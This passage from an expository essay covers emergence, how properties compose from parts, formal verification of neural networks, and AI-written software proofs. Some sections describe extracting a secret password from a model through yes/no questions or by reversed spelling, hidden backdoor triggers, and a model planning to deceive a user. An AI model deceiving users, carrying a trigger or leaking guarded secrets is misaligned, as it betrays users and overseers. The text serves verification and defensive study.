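The test compares two people forecasting the high-level process. One knows only its high-level history, while the other knows the history of every low-level detail. Each groups the histories that lead to the same forecast and tracks only the current group. This gives two minimal prediction machines, which the paper calls the ε-machine and the ν-machine. If they are equivalent, the low-level details add nothing to the forecast.

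For high-level descriptions that come from spatial coarse-graining, this equivalence guarantees three kinds of closure:

- **Informational closure:** low-level details do not improve predictions of the high-level process.
- **Causal closure:** someone can control the process at the high level alone, as a programmer does by editing code, whatever individual electrons do.
- **Computational closure:** merging states of the low-level prediction machine gives the high-level one.

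According to *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2025), informational and causal closure are equivalent, and both are stricter than computational closure.

The coarse version of Rule 146 passes the test because knowing the whole row doesn't improve predictions of the coarse cells. The number of live cells in Life fails it. Four live cells in a block remain four, but four isolated live cells all die, so the next count can be predicted from the grid but not from the current count alone.

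Passing this test would not certify an AI model, because the prediction machines depend on how likely different histories are. A high-level description might be enough to predict its own future states in ordinary conversations but not in one that an attacker designed. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition is stricter because it has to hold for every starting row.

### Forward passes and agents

A single forward pass takes so little compute that nobody needs a faster way to get its result, so irreducibility is not a serious obstacle to predicting it. The difficulty is the number of possible inputs. A certificate therefore needs to cover them all without running the network on each one, as the two-case proof does for the two-neuron network.

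An agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, and read the results. An agent running for thousands of steps is much closer to the Game of Life, because each action affects what it reads next, and a small early difference can change everything that follows. An agent that can write and run code can run any program, so if it had unlimited time and storage, whether it will ever take a certain action would be undecidable in general. Real agents have limits on both, so the question can be answered in principle, but there are far too many possible runs to try them all.

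Invariants can still apply to agents. Suppose every command an agent issues goes through a separate program that blocks all commands to send email. No single step can send an email by that route, so no sequence of steps can either, whatever the agent reads or writes. As with the speed limit in Life, the proof does not predict how the run will go. It holds only if the program recognises every such command, and it gives no protection if the agent can send email some other way.

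### The irreducibility argument against interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network by identifying its working parts and how they interact. Some critics argue that irreducibility makes mechanistic interpretability an unreliable basis for safety.

The critics argue by analogy with ecosystems and brains, which have so many interacting parts that, they hold, nobody can predict them in detail without letting them run. They expect advanced AI agents to be similar. This is weak evidence, because the difficulty of forecasting an ecosystem does not show that no shortcut exists. The same ignorance objection applies to Bedau. A better reason to accept the conclusion, at least in Israeli and Goldenfeld's sense of irreducibility, is that agents can run arbitrary programs.

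The critics infer from irreducibility that the most efficient way to predict an agent is to run it in its exact environment, and that access to its internals provides no shortcut. That may be true of predicting everything an agent will write over thousands of steps. But developers mostly want to know whether it will ever do certain things, and Rule 146 shows that a system can be very hard to predict in detail while some facts about all its runs are easy to prove. Irreducibility also does not prevent anyone from reading a system's present state. If researchers could tell from a model's internals that it was planning to deceive a user, they could stop it without predicting what it would have done next. Whether they can do this reliably is an empirical question.

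The critics instead recommend coarse-grained models and simple measures such as limiting the actions available to an agent. They accept that such models make only limited predictions. The email example supports this recommendation, but it doesn't show that studying the parts is useless. Israeli and Goldenfeld found their coarse-grainings by examining the detailed rules, and they could guarantee them only because they checked every combination of cells in three neighbouring blocks. Without the detailed rules, they could only have tested a coarse-graining on samples.

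The critics have a stronger argument when they say that the work may take too long. An elementary rule has only eight entries in its table, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to summarise blocks of seven cells as 0 or 1, and Song and Grochow needed a clever algorithm to search them. Nobody could search the possible summaries of a network with billions of weights like this, so finding a useful one would depend on the network having structure that researchers can recognise.

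Remmelt, another critic of interpretability, thinks the problem goes beyond irreducibility. Someone could repeat an irreducible computation exactly, but an AI system in the world interacts with noisy surroundings that nobody can scan and simulate. Interpretability covers the model's computation but leaves out what people and machines do with its outputs and how the effects come back as new inputs.

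This is a strong objection to predicting what an agent will do, but a weaker one to certifying the agent, because a certificate can cover every possible input without anyone predicting which will arrive. The guarantee about email, for example, holds whatever the agent reads. But Remmelt is right about specifications that concern effects in the world. Whether an agent ever causes someone to lose money depends partly on what people do with its advice, so a proof would need assumptions about those people that nobody could derive from the weights.

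## Which properties pass from parts to wholes

The proofs about Life and Rule 146 followed from the rule for a single cell. The developer of a model with billions of weights would prefer to check its parts one at a time and combine the results, which works for some properties. Ten one-kilogram bricks weigh ten kilograms in any arrangement, but whether a stack of them falls over depends on how they are stacked.

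### When a whole is just the sum of its parts

Wimsatt's *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006) gives four conditions that a property must meet for the whole to be a mere aggregate of its parts. The table shows his ratings for mass and volume. It also includes the accuracy of the two-neuron network, with its neurons as the parts.

| Condition | Mass | Volume of mixed liquids | Network accuracy |
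|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, changes nothing | Yes | For some divisions into parts | No |
| Adding or removing parts changes only the amount | Yes | Yes | Yes, but by no fixed rule |
| Taking the system apart and regrouping the parts changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parts neither help nor hinder one another | Yes | No | No |

Mass is the only true aggregate among Wimsatt's examples, and even mass is not exactly additive. A helium nucleus is about 0.75% lighter than its protons and neutrons are separately, and the exact conservation law covers mass and energy together. Volume is not additive because the parts interact. Fifty millilitres of water and fifty of alcohol make only about 96 millilitres, because the molecules pack more closely in the mixture.

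To see why accuracy fails, we can remove neurons from the network and count how many of its four answers are still right.

| Neurons kept | Outputs for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 50% |
| h1 only | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 75% |
| h2 only | 0, 0, 0, −2 | 25% |
| Both | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 100% |

On its own, h1 raises accuracy by 25 percentage points and h2 lowers it by 25. But h2 improves accuracy when combined with h1, because it corrects h1's one mistake. Adding the separate effects therefore gives an incorrect prediction of 50% for the full network. Swapping the two neurons while leaving the output weights in place reduces accuracy to 25%.

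Wimsatt stresses that a property can be an aggregate under one division into parts and not under another. A model's accuracy is an aggregate if we divide up the test instead of the network. Its accuracy on 1,000 questions is the average of its accuracies on the first 500 and the last 500, and the order of the questions makes no difference. Similarly, someone proving that a network meets a specification for every input can split the inputs into groups and prove it for each group separately, as in the two-case proof.

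Properties can also look like aggregates when they aren't. Wimsatt's example is a chain of amplifiers, whose total amplification is the product of the separate ones, in any order. But real amplifiers have a maximum output. Suppose amplifier A multiplies its input by 10 but can't output more than 50, and amplifier B multiplies its input by 2 but can't output more than 200. An input of 10 becomes 100 if A comes first, and 50 if B does. Multiplying the separate amplifications gives the right total only for signals small enough to stay below the limits, and someone who had tested only small signals would not know that.

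A property that fails the conditions can still be explained. A coil, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source can form an oscillator although no part oscillates alone, and engineers can calculate its frequency from the parts and the wiring. Wimsatt calls such properties emergent because they depend on how the parts are organised, and he considers this kind of emergence fully compatible with reduction.

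He borrows the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between systems like this circuit, whose parts an engineer can fully describe in isolation, and evolved systems, whose parts developed together and may not be clearly separable. A neural network is like the circuit at the level of weights and neurons, but the larger components researchers look for are more like the parts of an evolved system, because training adjusts all the weights together.

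### Parts that interact weakly

A system that is not an aggregate may still be easy to analyse if its parts have little effect on one another. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls such systems nearly decomposable. He describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room are at nearly the same temperature after several hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

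In the short run, then, each room behaves almost independently. In the long run, the rooms affect one another only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens.

Simon uses a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, to show how much separability can shorten a search. Finding the combination by trial and error would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar can solve the dials one at a time, which takes about 500 attempts on average.

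Near-decomposability gives approximations, so a certificate based on it also needs a proven limit on the error. Such a limit is easier to find for heat than for a language model. A small heat leak causes a small change in temperature, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny influence from another part of the network can change which one the model outputs, and so change the rest of the reply.

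Simon thought that very few conceivable systems were nearly decomposable, but that such systems were common in nature because complex things evolve much faster from stable parts. He also allowed for another explanation, that complex systems without this structure "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". Researchers who find tidy components in a trained network may likewise be missing whatever in it lacks this structure.

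### Properties of one run and properties of many

Computer scientists sort properties more exactly, by looking at a system's runs. A run is the whole sequence of states a system goes through. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define a property as a set of runs. A program has the property if all its possible runs are in the set.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, such as an agent sending an email. (This use of "safety" is older than AI safety and much narrower.) If a run violates a safety property, the violation happens at a definite point, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, such as the agent replying. Whatever has happened so far in a run, the good thing can still happen.

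Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The two need different kinds of proof. An invariant can establish safety. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever, such as the number of tasks left to do. Adding a deadline turns liveness into safety, because if an agent must reply within 500 tokens, one can tell by token 501 whether it has failed.

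Safety properties often pass from parts to wholes, because every run of a combined system contains a run of each component. A component that never sends an email, whatever its input, will therefore not send one inside a larger system. If no component sends email, the system doesn't either. If a component behaves well only on certain inputs, the proof must also show that the other components supply those inputs, which is the purpose of assume-guarantee reasoning.

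Secrecy, by contrast, cannot be judged from a model's answers alone. Suppose a model has a password in its instructions and never prints it, but truthfully answers questions such as "Does it start with A?" An attacker needs at most 25 such questions per letter, and can solve the letters one at a time, like the dials of Simon's safe. A "no" to the question about A leaks information because the model would have said "yes" if the password had started with A. The answer alone does not show this, because a model that knew nothing about the password could also have said "no".

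*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs. Examples include secrecy and a limit on the average response time over all runs.

Clarkson and Schneider prove that if a fixed number of runs, k, is always enough to demonstrate a violation of a hyperproperty, one can verify it by proving an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. For example, two copies are enough to verify that changing the password never changes the replies of a model without randomness. Clarkson and Schneider did not find a complete method for verifying hyperproperties in general.

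A hyperproperty can also fail when a system loses some of its possible runs, which cannot happen to a property of single runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It can produce either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. But a version that always outputs the secret bit reveals it every time, even though the original could do the same on any run.

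This matters for language models because they normally give every token a nonzero probability, so a model could produce any reply whatever password is in its instructions. If secrecy required only that every reply remain possible, a model that printed the password 99% of the time would pass. A useful definition of secrecy for these models has to limit how much the password changes the *probabilities* of replies.

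### Secure parts in an insecure whole

Two components can each reveal nothing about a message on their own but reveal all of it together. Suppose the message is one bit and the key is a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Component A outputs the XOR of the message and the key, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and component B outputs the key. Each output alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message is, but the XOR of the two outputs is the message.

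| Message | Key | A's output | B's output | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A outputs 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whichever message it receives. B never receives the message. Each component would pass any test of whether its own output reveals the message, yet the last column always equals the message because A and B share a key. If B output a fresh random bit instead, the two outputs together would reveal nothing about the message.

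The same method can split a secret among ten components so that it can be recovered from all ten but any nine reveal nothing about it. Checking the components in pairs, or even in groups of nine, would not find the problem.

A designer might notice that components share a key, but Daryl McCullough found in the late 1980s that components could also become insecure merely by exchanging messages. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), he studied noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to what the public can observe. His generalised version, for systems that make random choices, requires that whatever the public observes could have occurred with any secret inputs.

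In the usual example, two machines each receive secret messages and send secret messages at random moments. At some point, machine A publicly announces that counting is over. Each machine then announces whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Neither announcement alone reveals anything about the secret inputs. Any number of inputs is compatible with "odd", because the machine may have sent one random message more or fewer.

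Now suppose that all of A's secret messages go to B and all of B's go to A, while A also receives secret messages from outside. Both machines count every message that passes between them. Their announcements therefore match if an even number of secret messages came from outside, and differ if the number was odd. Anyone who compares the two public announcements learns something about the secret inputs.

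McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, observed that guarantees like this all have the same form. For any two runs of a system, there must be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. Generalised noninterference lets the third run have whatever secret outputs it needs. But once the machines are connected, A's secret outputs are B's secret inputs, so the third run of A has to fit the third run of B, which the separate guarantees do not ensure. In the counting example, A can correct its own total by sending one more message, but that message changes B's total too.

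Whether a property passes from parts to the whole therefore depends partly on how the parts are connected. If messages go only from A to B, one can choose A's third run first and then find a run of B that fits it. McLean proved that generalised noninterference survives this kind of connection, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's similar conjecture that noninterference is composable without feedback. With feedback, B's adjusted messages return to A and may be incompatible with the run chosen for A. Two AI agents that reply to each other form a feedback loop, so these one-way results do not cover them.

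Some stricter definitions still hold when systems are connected with feedback. One is separability, under which any complete secret history, including the outputs, is compatible with any public history. This leaves no secret outputs to adjust, so the runs fit together automatically. However, separability also prevents public events from influencing secret ones, which rules out some useful systems. McCullough's own solution was restrictiveness, and McCullough (1990) reports in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that restrictive systems remain restrictive when connected.

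The problem also affects working software. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) shows that two programs can each meet a secrecy condition that several practical programming tools enforce, yet form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

### Privacy losses that add up

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much the result of an analysis can reveal about any one person in a dataset. This guarantee has a simple composition rule.

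Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever stolen from an employer. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A thief says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest employee with probability 1/4, so nobody can be sure from an answer what that person did. With enough people, researchers can still estimate the proportion of thieves.

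The general definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's data. An analysis has privacy loss at most ε if, for every such pair and every possible result r,

P(r from D) ≤ e^ε × P(r from D′)

In the survey, e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε gives better privacy, and at ε = 0 the results reveal nothing about any individual.

Now suppose someone publishes two analyses of the same data, with losses of at most ε₁ and ε₂ and independent random choices. The probability of getting result r from the first and s from the second is the product of the separate probabilities, so

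P(r and s from D) = P(r from D) × P(s from D)
≤ e^ε₁ × P(r from D′) × e^ε₂ × P(s from D′)
= e^(ε₁ + ε₂) × P(r and s from D′)

The total privacy loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. If the survey asks the same question twice, with fresh coin flips each time, a thief answers "yes" both times with probability 9/16 and an honest employee does so with probability 1/16. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, the product of the ratios of 3 for each answer.

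The proof also works if the second analyst chooses a question after seeing the first result, as long as the second analysis stays within its limit whatever the first result was. The XOR example breaks this condition. Each output alone has a loss of zero, but once A's output is known, the message determines B's output. Adding the two losses would give zero, which is wrong because the probabilities are not independent.

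The limits compose because each one holds for every dataset and every result, so no untested combination can break it. The law for combining the parts is also known, since independent probabilities multiply. And because the guarantee is a number instead of a yes or no, it can weaken without becoming false. But a hundred analyses with ε = 0.1 have a total limit of 10, which is very weak because it allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 22,000. Later theorems give slower growth, but with a small chance that the limit fails.

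Developers can use this rule to certify a limit on how much a trained model reveals about any one training example. They cap each example's influence, add random noise at every training step, and combine the privacy losses from thousands of steps into one limit for the finished weights. The limit covers everything the model later outputs, as long as the model doesn't use the training data again. It protects individual examples, but not a secret that appears in many of them.

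### Requirements for AI systems

Requirements for AI systems differ in how precisely people can specify them, whether a violation shows up in a single run or only when runs are compared, and whether there is a rule for combining guarantees about the parts into a guarantee about the whole.

| Requirement | Can it be specified? | One run or many? | Is a composition rule known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output format | Yes | One | Yes, check the final output |
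| Never producing a listed string | Yes | One | Yes, if the check covers joins |
| Small input changes have small effects | Yes for numbers, harder for text | Two | Yes, multiply the limits |
| Fairness | Yes, in several competing ways | Two or many | For some definitions |
| No hidden trigger | Only if the harmful behaviour is | One or two | No general rule |
| Honesty | Only in part | One or many, plus outside facts | No |

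A fixed format is the easiest property to guarantee. At each step, the software around a model can rule out every token that would make a valid reply impossible, and it can reject replies that do not finish in time. The proof that this works does not depend on the model's weights, but a correctly formatted reply may still be wrong.

A filter that checks each component's output for a listed string can miss one that forms when outputs are joined, as when one component outputs "pass" and the next outputs "word". For a string of n characters, it is enough to check each output and then the last n − 1 characters of each output together with the first n − 1 of the next, provided that every output is at least n − 1 characters long. This filter blocks only the listed string, so a model can still spell the password backwards.

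Limits on how much each layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs multiply across layers. If one layer can enlarge the difference by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they can enlarge it by at most 6. This rule is reliable, but the limit it gives is often much higher than the true one. In the two-neuron network, h1 and h2 each change by at most as much as x + y does. The output weights are 1 and −2, so the rule limits the change in the output to three times the change in x + y. The true limit is one times that change, because h2's effect partly cancels h1's. For fifty layers with a limit of 2 each, the rule gives a combined limit of about 10¹⁵.

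Some kinds of fairness pass from parts to wholes. If changing an applicant's sex in an otherwise identical application never changes the output of any component, it can't change the final decision. Equal approval rates may not carry over in this way. Suppose a lender requires applicants to pass two checks, and each check passes half the men and half the women. If the same men pass both checks but no woman passes both, the lender approves half the men and no women.

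A hidden trigger is a phrase or pattern that switches a model to harmful behaviour. If someone has specified the harm, such as running a particular command, it is a safety property that the model never does it on any input. Otherwise, finding a trigger means comparing replies with and without each possible phrase, but many harmless phrases, such as "answer in French", also change the reply. Looking for a suspicious component may not help, because a trigger can consist of two ordinary words. If x and y in the two-neuron network each detected one of the words, each detector would look harmless, and h2 would respond only when both words were present. Cryptographic methods can make some triggers even harder to find.

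Honesty is partly about single statements, which can be true or false, and partly about many runs, since a model might answer the same question differently depending on who asks. Specifying honesty, like specifying deception, requires outside facts, but it also requires an account of what the model represents as true. Even with such a specification, parts that look honest can form a misleading whole. Suppose one component selects results from ten drug trials and another describes the selected results accurately. If the first selects only the three trials that succeeded, every sentence in the report is true, but a reader will still form a false belief about the drug.

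## Proving a property piece by piece

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard way to combine proofs about components that behave well only on certain inputs. It means proving that each component meets its guarantee whenever its assumption holds, then checking that the components' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions.

### Assumptions and guarantees

The computer scientist Amir Pnueli gave the method its usual form in *In Transition from Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1985). The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that component M meets guarantee G in every run in which its surroundings meet assumption A. The simplest rule for combining two components is:

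⟨anything⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩

⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩

Therefore: ⟨anything⟩ M₁ and M₂ together ⟨G⟩

Suppose a language model decides how much of a drug a pump gives a patient each hour. The specification, G, is that the patient never receives more than 120 millilitres in a day. M₁ is a limiter, a few lines of code between the model and the pump. It forwards any request from 0 to 5 millilitres, replaces larger numbers with 5 and anything else with 0. Its output therefore satisfies A, which is that every amount is between 0 and 5 millilitres, whatever the model writes. M₂ is the pump, which delivers the amount it receives once an hour. If A holds, the daily total is at most 24 × 5 = 120 millilitres, so G holds.

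Neither step involves the language model's weights, so the hospital could replace the model without redoing the proof. But this also means the proof guarantees only that the model can't cause an overdose by this route. The model can still give a patient far too little.

A also has to mean the same thing in both proofs. If the limiter counted in millilitres and the pump in five-millilitre teaspoons, each proof would be correct but the patient could get five times the permitted dose. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after a similar mismatch, in which one program supplied figures in pound-seconds and another treated them as newton-seconds.

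When components send messages to each other, each one's assumption may be the other's guarantee, but the proof need not be circular. Suppose two agents read only each other's messages, and each guarantees never to send a certain malicious link unless it has already received it. If the link were ever sent, the first agent to send it could not have received it before, so that agent would have broken its guarantee. Hence neither agent ever sends the link. Misra and Chandy published a rule for arguments like this in *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981).

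The argument works because each guarantee depends only on what happened earlier. It can fail when guarantees depend on current values. For example, if one component sets x to the current value of y while the other sets y to the current value of x, each guarantees a 0 whenever the other supplies a 0. But x = y = 1 also satisfies both rules. Circular arguments can also fail for liveness properties. If two agents each guarantee to finish their half of a report some time after the other has finished, both can wait forever without breaking their guarantees.

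With language models, the hard part is proving the guarantees about each component. A capable model that is given the link spelled backwards and asked to reverse it will probably send the link, which breaks the guarantee that a model sends the link only if it has received it. The rule for combining the guarantees is still valid, but it relies on guarantees that are false.

### A network as a chain of components

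The layers of a neural network form a chain, so a verifier (a program that tries to prove a specification) can treat each layer as a component. It starts with the set of inputs in the specification and computes a set that contains every output the first layer can produce from them. It then assumes that the second layer's inputs lie in that set, and continues this way through the last layer.

The simplest sets to use are intervals. In the two-neuron network, let x and y each be anywhere from 0 to 1:

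| Quantity | Interval |
|---|---|
| x + y | [0, 2] |
| h1 = max(0, x + y) | [0, 2] |
| h2 = max(0, x + y − 1) | [0, 1] |
| output = h1 − 2·h2 | [0 − 2, 2 − 0] = [−2, 2] |

Every step is correct, but the two-case proof showed that the true range is [0, 1], so the interval is four times too wide. An output of −2 would require h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, which means that x + y would have to be 0 and 2 at the same time. The intervals record the range of each neuron but not the fact that both neurons depend on the same sum.

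Interval arithmetic takes only about as much compute as two forward passes. Rounding aside, any specification it proves does hold, but it often can't prove one that holds. Here it proves that the output never exceeds 3, but not that it never exceeds 1.

Each layer has a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the layer can enlarge a difference between inputs. Multiplying these constants gives a similarly loose limit for the whole network. If each of fifty layers has a constant of 1.2, the combined limit is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, so the proof allows a change of 0.001 in the input to change the output by about 9. Researchers can train networks so that every layer's constant is at most 1, which keeps the combined limit at or below 1, but this usually makes them less accurate.

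Attention causes a further difficulty. Hyunjik Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A proof about a language model would therefore first have to bound the inputs to each attention layer.

### How verifiers tighten the bounds

Linear relaxation keeps some of the connections that intervals lose. Instead of replacing x + y with a range, the verifier keeps it as an unknown, s, and bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. Since s is never negative, h1 is exactly s. For h2, the following holds for every s from 0 to 2:

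(s − 1)/2 ≤ h2 ≤ s/2

The output is s − 2·h2, so it is at least s − s = 0 and at most s − (s − 1) = 1, which is the exact range.

The choice of lines affects how tight the proven bound is. The lower line h2 ≥ 0 is also valid, but it would prove only that the output is at most 2. Even well-chosen lines leave gaps in deep networks, and the gaps accumulate from layer to layer.

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases, usually at the point where some neuron switches on. This method is called branch-and-bound. Splitting the example at s = 1 gives the two-case proof, because h2 is zero in one case and s − 1 in the other, with no gap in either. If the bounds for a case are tight enough to prove the property, the verifier drops that case. Otherwise, it splits the case again. Forty undecided neurons can produce 2⁴⁰ cases, or about a trillion, and exact verification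 of such networks is NP-complete.

Verifiers can also be wrong about a network as it runs on a chip, because many calculate with exact real numbers, while chips round their results. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took inputs for which a verifier had reported robustness and constructed altered images that the classifiers mislabelled. SoundnessBench, a set of test networks with hidden counterexamples, has exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

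Researchers compare their verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The benchmarks for 2025 included the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights. One property is that if another aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. A low score favours that advice. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, for which the task was to prove that tiny changes to a particular photograph never alter its label. The transformers in the competition, which share the basic design of language models, had fewer than 100,000 weights.

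The leading developers do not publish the sizes of their newest models, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 language model, has 400 billion weights, about 2,900 times as many as VGG-16. The properties to be proved differ even more. A proof about small changes to one photograph covers a tiny region of possible inputs, but a proof that no English prompt makes the model reveal the password would have to cover every conversation in English. Rewording a prompt is also not a small numerical change. Verifiers will improve, and researchers are trying to build proofs from explanations of how a network works, but nobody is close to verifying a frontier language model this way.

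### Networks inside ordinary software

In a car or a medical device, the network may be small, and engineers can write equations for much of the rest of the system. Then they can look for a specification of the network that is easy enough to verify and strong enough to make the whole system safe.

Pasareanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, tried this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a network that estimates its position from camera images. They left the network out of the analysis and computed the weakest assumption about its estimates under which the aircraft would stay safe. They did not prove that the network meets this assumption. That would require a precise definition of which images show an aircraft two metres left of the centre line, and nobody has one. The assumption can instead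 serve as a monitor that checks the estimates as the aircraft moves.

With simpler inputs, engineers can prove both halves. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) connects them using a language called Vehicle. An engineer writes a specification ψ for the network. A network verifier proves that the network meets ψ, and a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs written by people or AI) checks a proof that the whole system is safe with *any* controller that meets ψ.

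The example is a car in a crosswind, on a road that extends 3 units either side of its centre line. At each step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor reports the car's distance from the centre with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the latest reading r and the previous reading r₀, and it outputs a change in velocity. The specification ψ requires the output to differ from r₀ − 2r by less than 1.25 whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

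To see why this is enough, let p and p₀ be the latest and previous positions, e and e₀ the errors in the two readings, d the network's deviation from r₀ − 2r, and g the next change in the wind. If v is the car's old velocity and w is the current wind speed, then:

next position = p + (v + output) + (w + g)

v + w = p − p₀, because this was the car's last movement

output = r₀ − 2r + d = (p₀ + e₀) − 2(p + e) + d

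Substituting the second and third lines into the first cancels the positions and leaves:

next position = e₀ − 2e + d + g

The distance from the centre is therefore less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, and the car stays on the road.

This proof is circular in the same harmless way as the one about the malicious link. The network's guarantee assumes readings within 3.25. That follows from the car being within 3 units of the centre, which depends on what the network did earlier. If the car starts at rest in the middle of the road with no wind, the guarantee holds at every later step by induction.

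Automated tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually prove safety only for a limited time, and Daggitt and colleagues note that the tools' performance degrades quickly as that time grows. The theorem about the car has no time limit, and the researchers checked it in four proof assistants. In one of these, Rocq, they also proved that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely when its physics follows a set of differential equations.

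Both results assume that the equations describe the world correctly. The result for the car also assumes that the wind and the sensor error stay within their limits. The approach works because the network's inputs are a few numbers with a known meaning, and someone could write ψ in terms of them.

Large general-purpose models rarely have such a convenient specification. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, say that verifying these models directly faces severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend not giving such a model direct control of a vehicle. In their design, each neural component would come with a contract stating, for example, the weather and sensor quality it assumes and how uncertain its outputs may be. They note that a contract does not prove that the component meets it. The design therefore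 also includes a monitor and a simpler, verified controller that takes over when the monitor detects a problem, so the system's safety depends less on the component that nobody can verify.

### Proofs that AI writes for ordinary code

For a long time, proofs about ordinary programs took too much work for most projects. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified C compiler whose proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. AI has changed this quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem.

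The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all.

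The proofs total about 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The whole project took a few weeks.

Rocq's kernel, a small program, checks every step, so nobody has to read all those lines or trust Claude to have written them correctly. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again.

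OpenNET reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. Where it had to change the code, the proof covers the corrected version. It could not complete a proof for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these.

The guarantees apply to a model of the computer in which each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. They do not cover bugs caused by multiple threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. The specification requires only that a program not crash or fail an assertion, so a program can meet it and still give wrong answers.

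Bugs in the layers below a verified program can still affect it. On the blog kirancodes, a programmer describes testing lean-zip, which includes a proof that decompressing a compressed file restores the original for any input under one gigabyte. In over 105 million test runs, a Claude agent found no memory bugs in the verified code, but it found one in the runtime of Lean, the language the program is written in. That bug affected every version of Lean released by then.

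Anthropic and Theorem worked with compiled programs, which removes one such layer because the proof no longer assumes that the compiler is free of bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most servers.

A specification can be wrong too. Claude also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. To see whether that account matched the real Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases. The researchers could check the specification this way because Python already has a reference implementation, but none exists for a property such as "never deceives a user". Tolmach and Klaus,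 who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck is moving to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions.

### Why code is easier than weights

Programmers divide code into functions, and a good function has a job that they can describe without explaining how the code does it. For example, "given a buffer with room for n bytes, write at most n bytes" is a complete contract for memory safety. The proof for the calling code needs only this sentence, even if the function is long. If the function breaks its contract, a programmer can fix it without changing the rest of the program.

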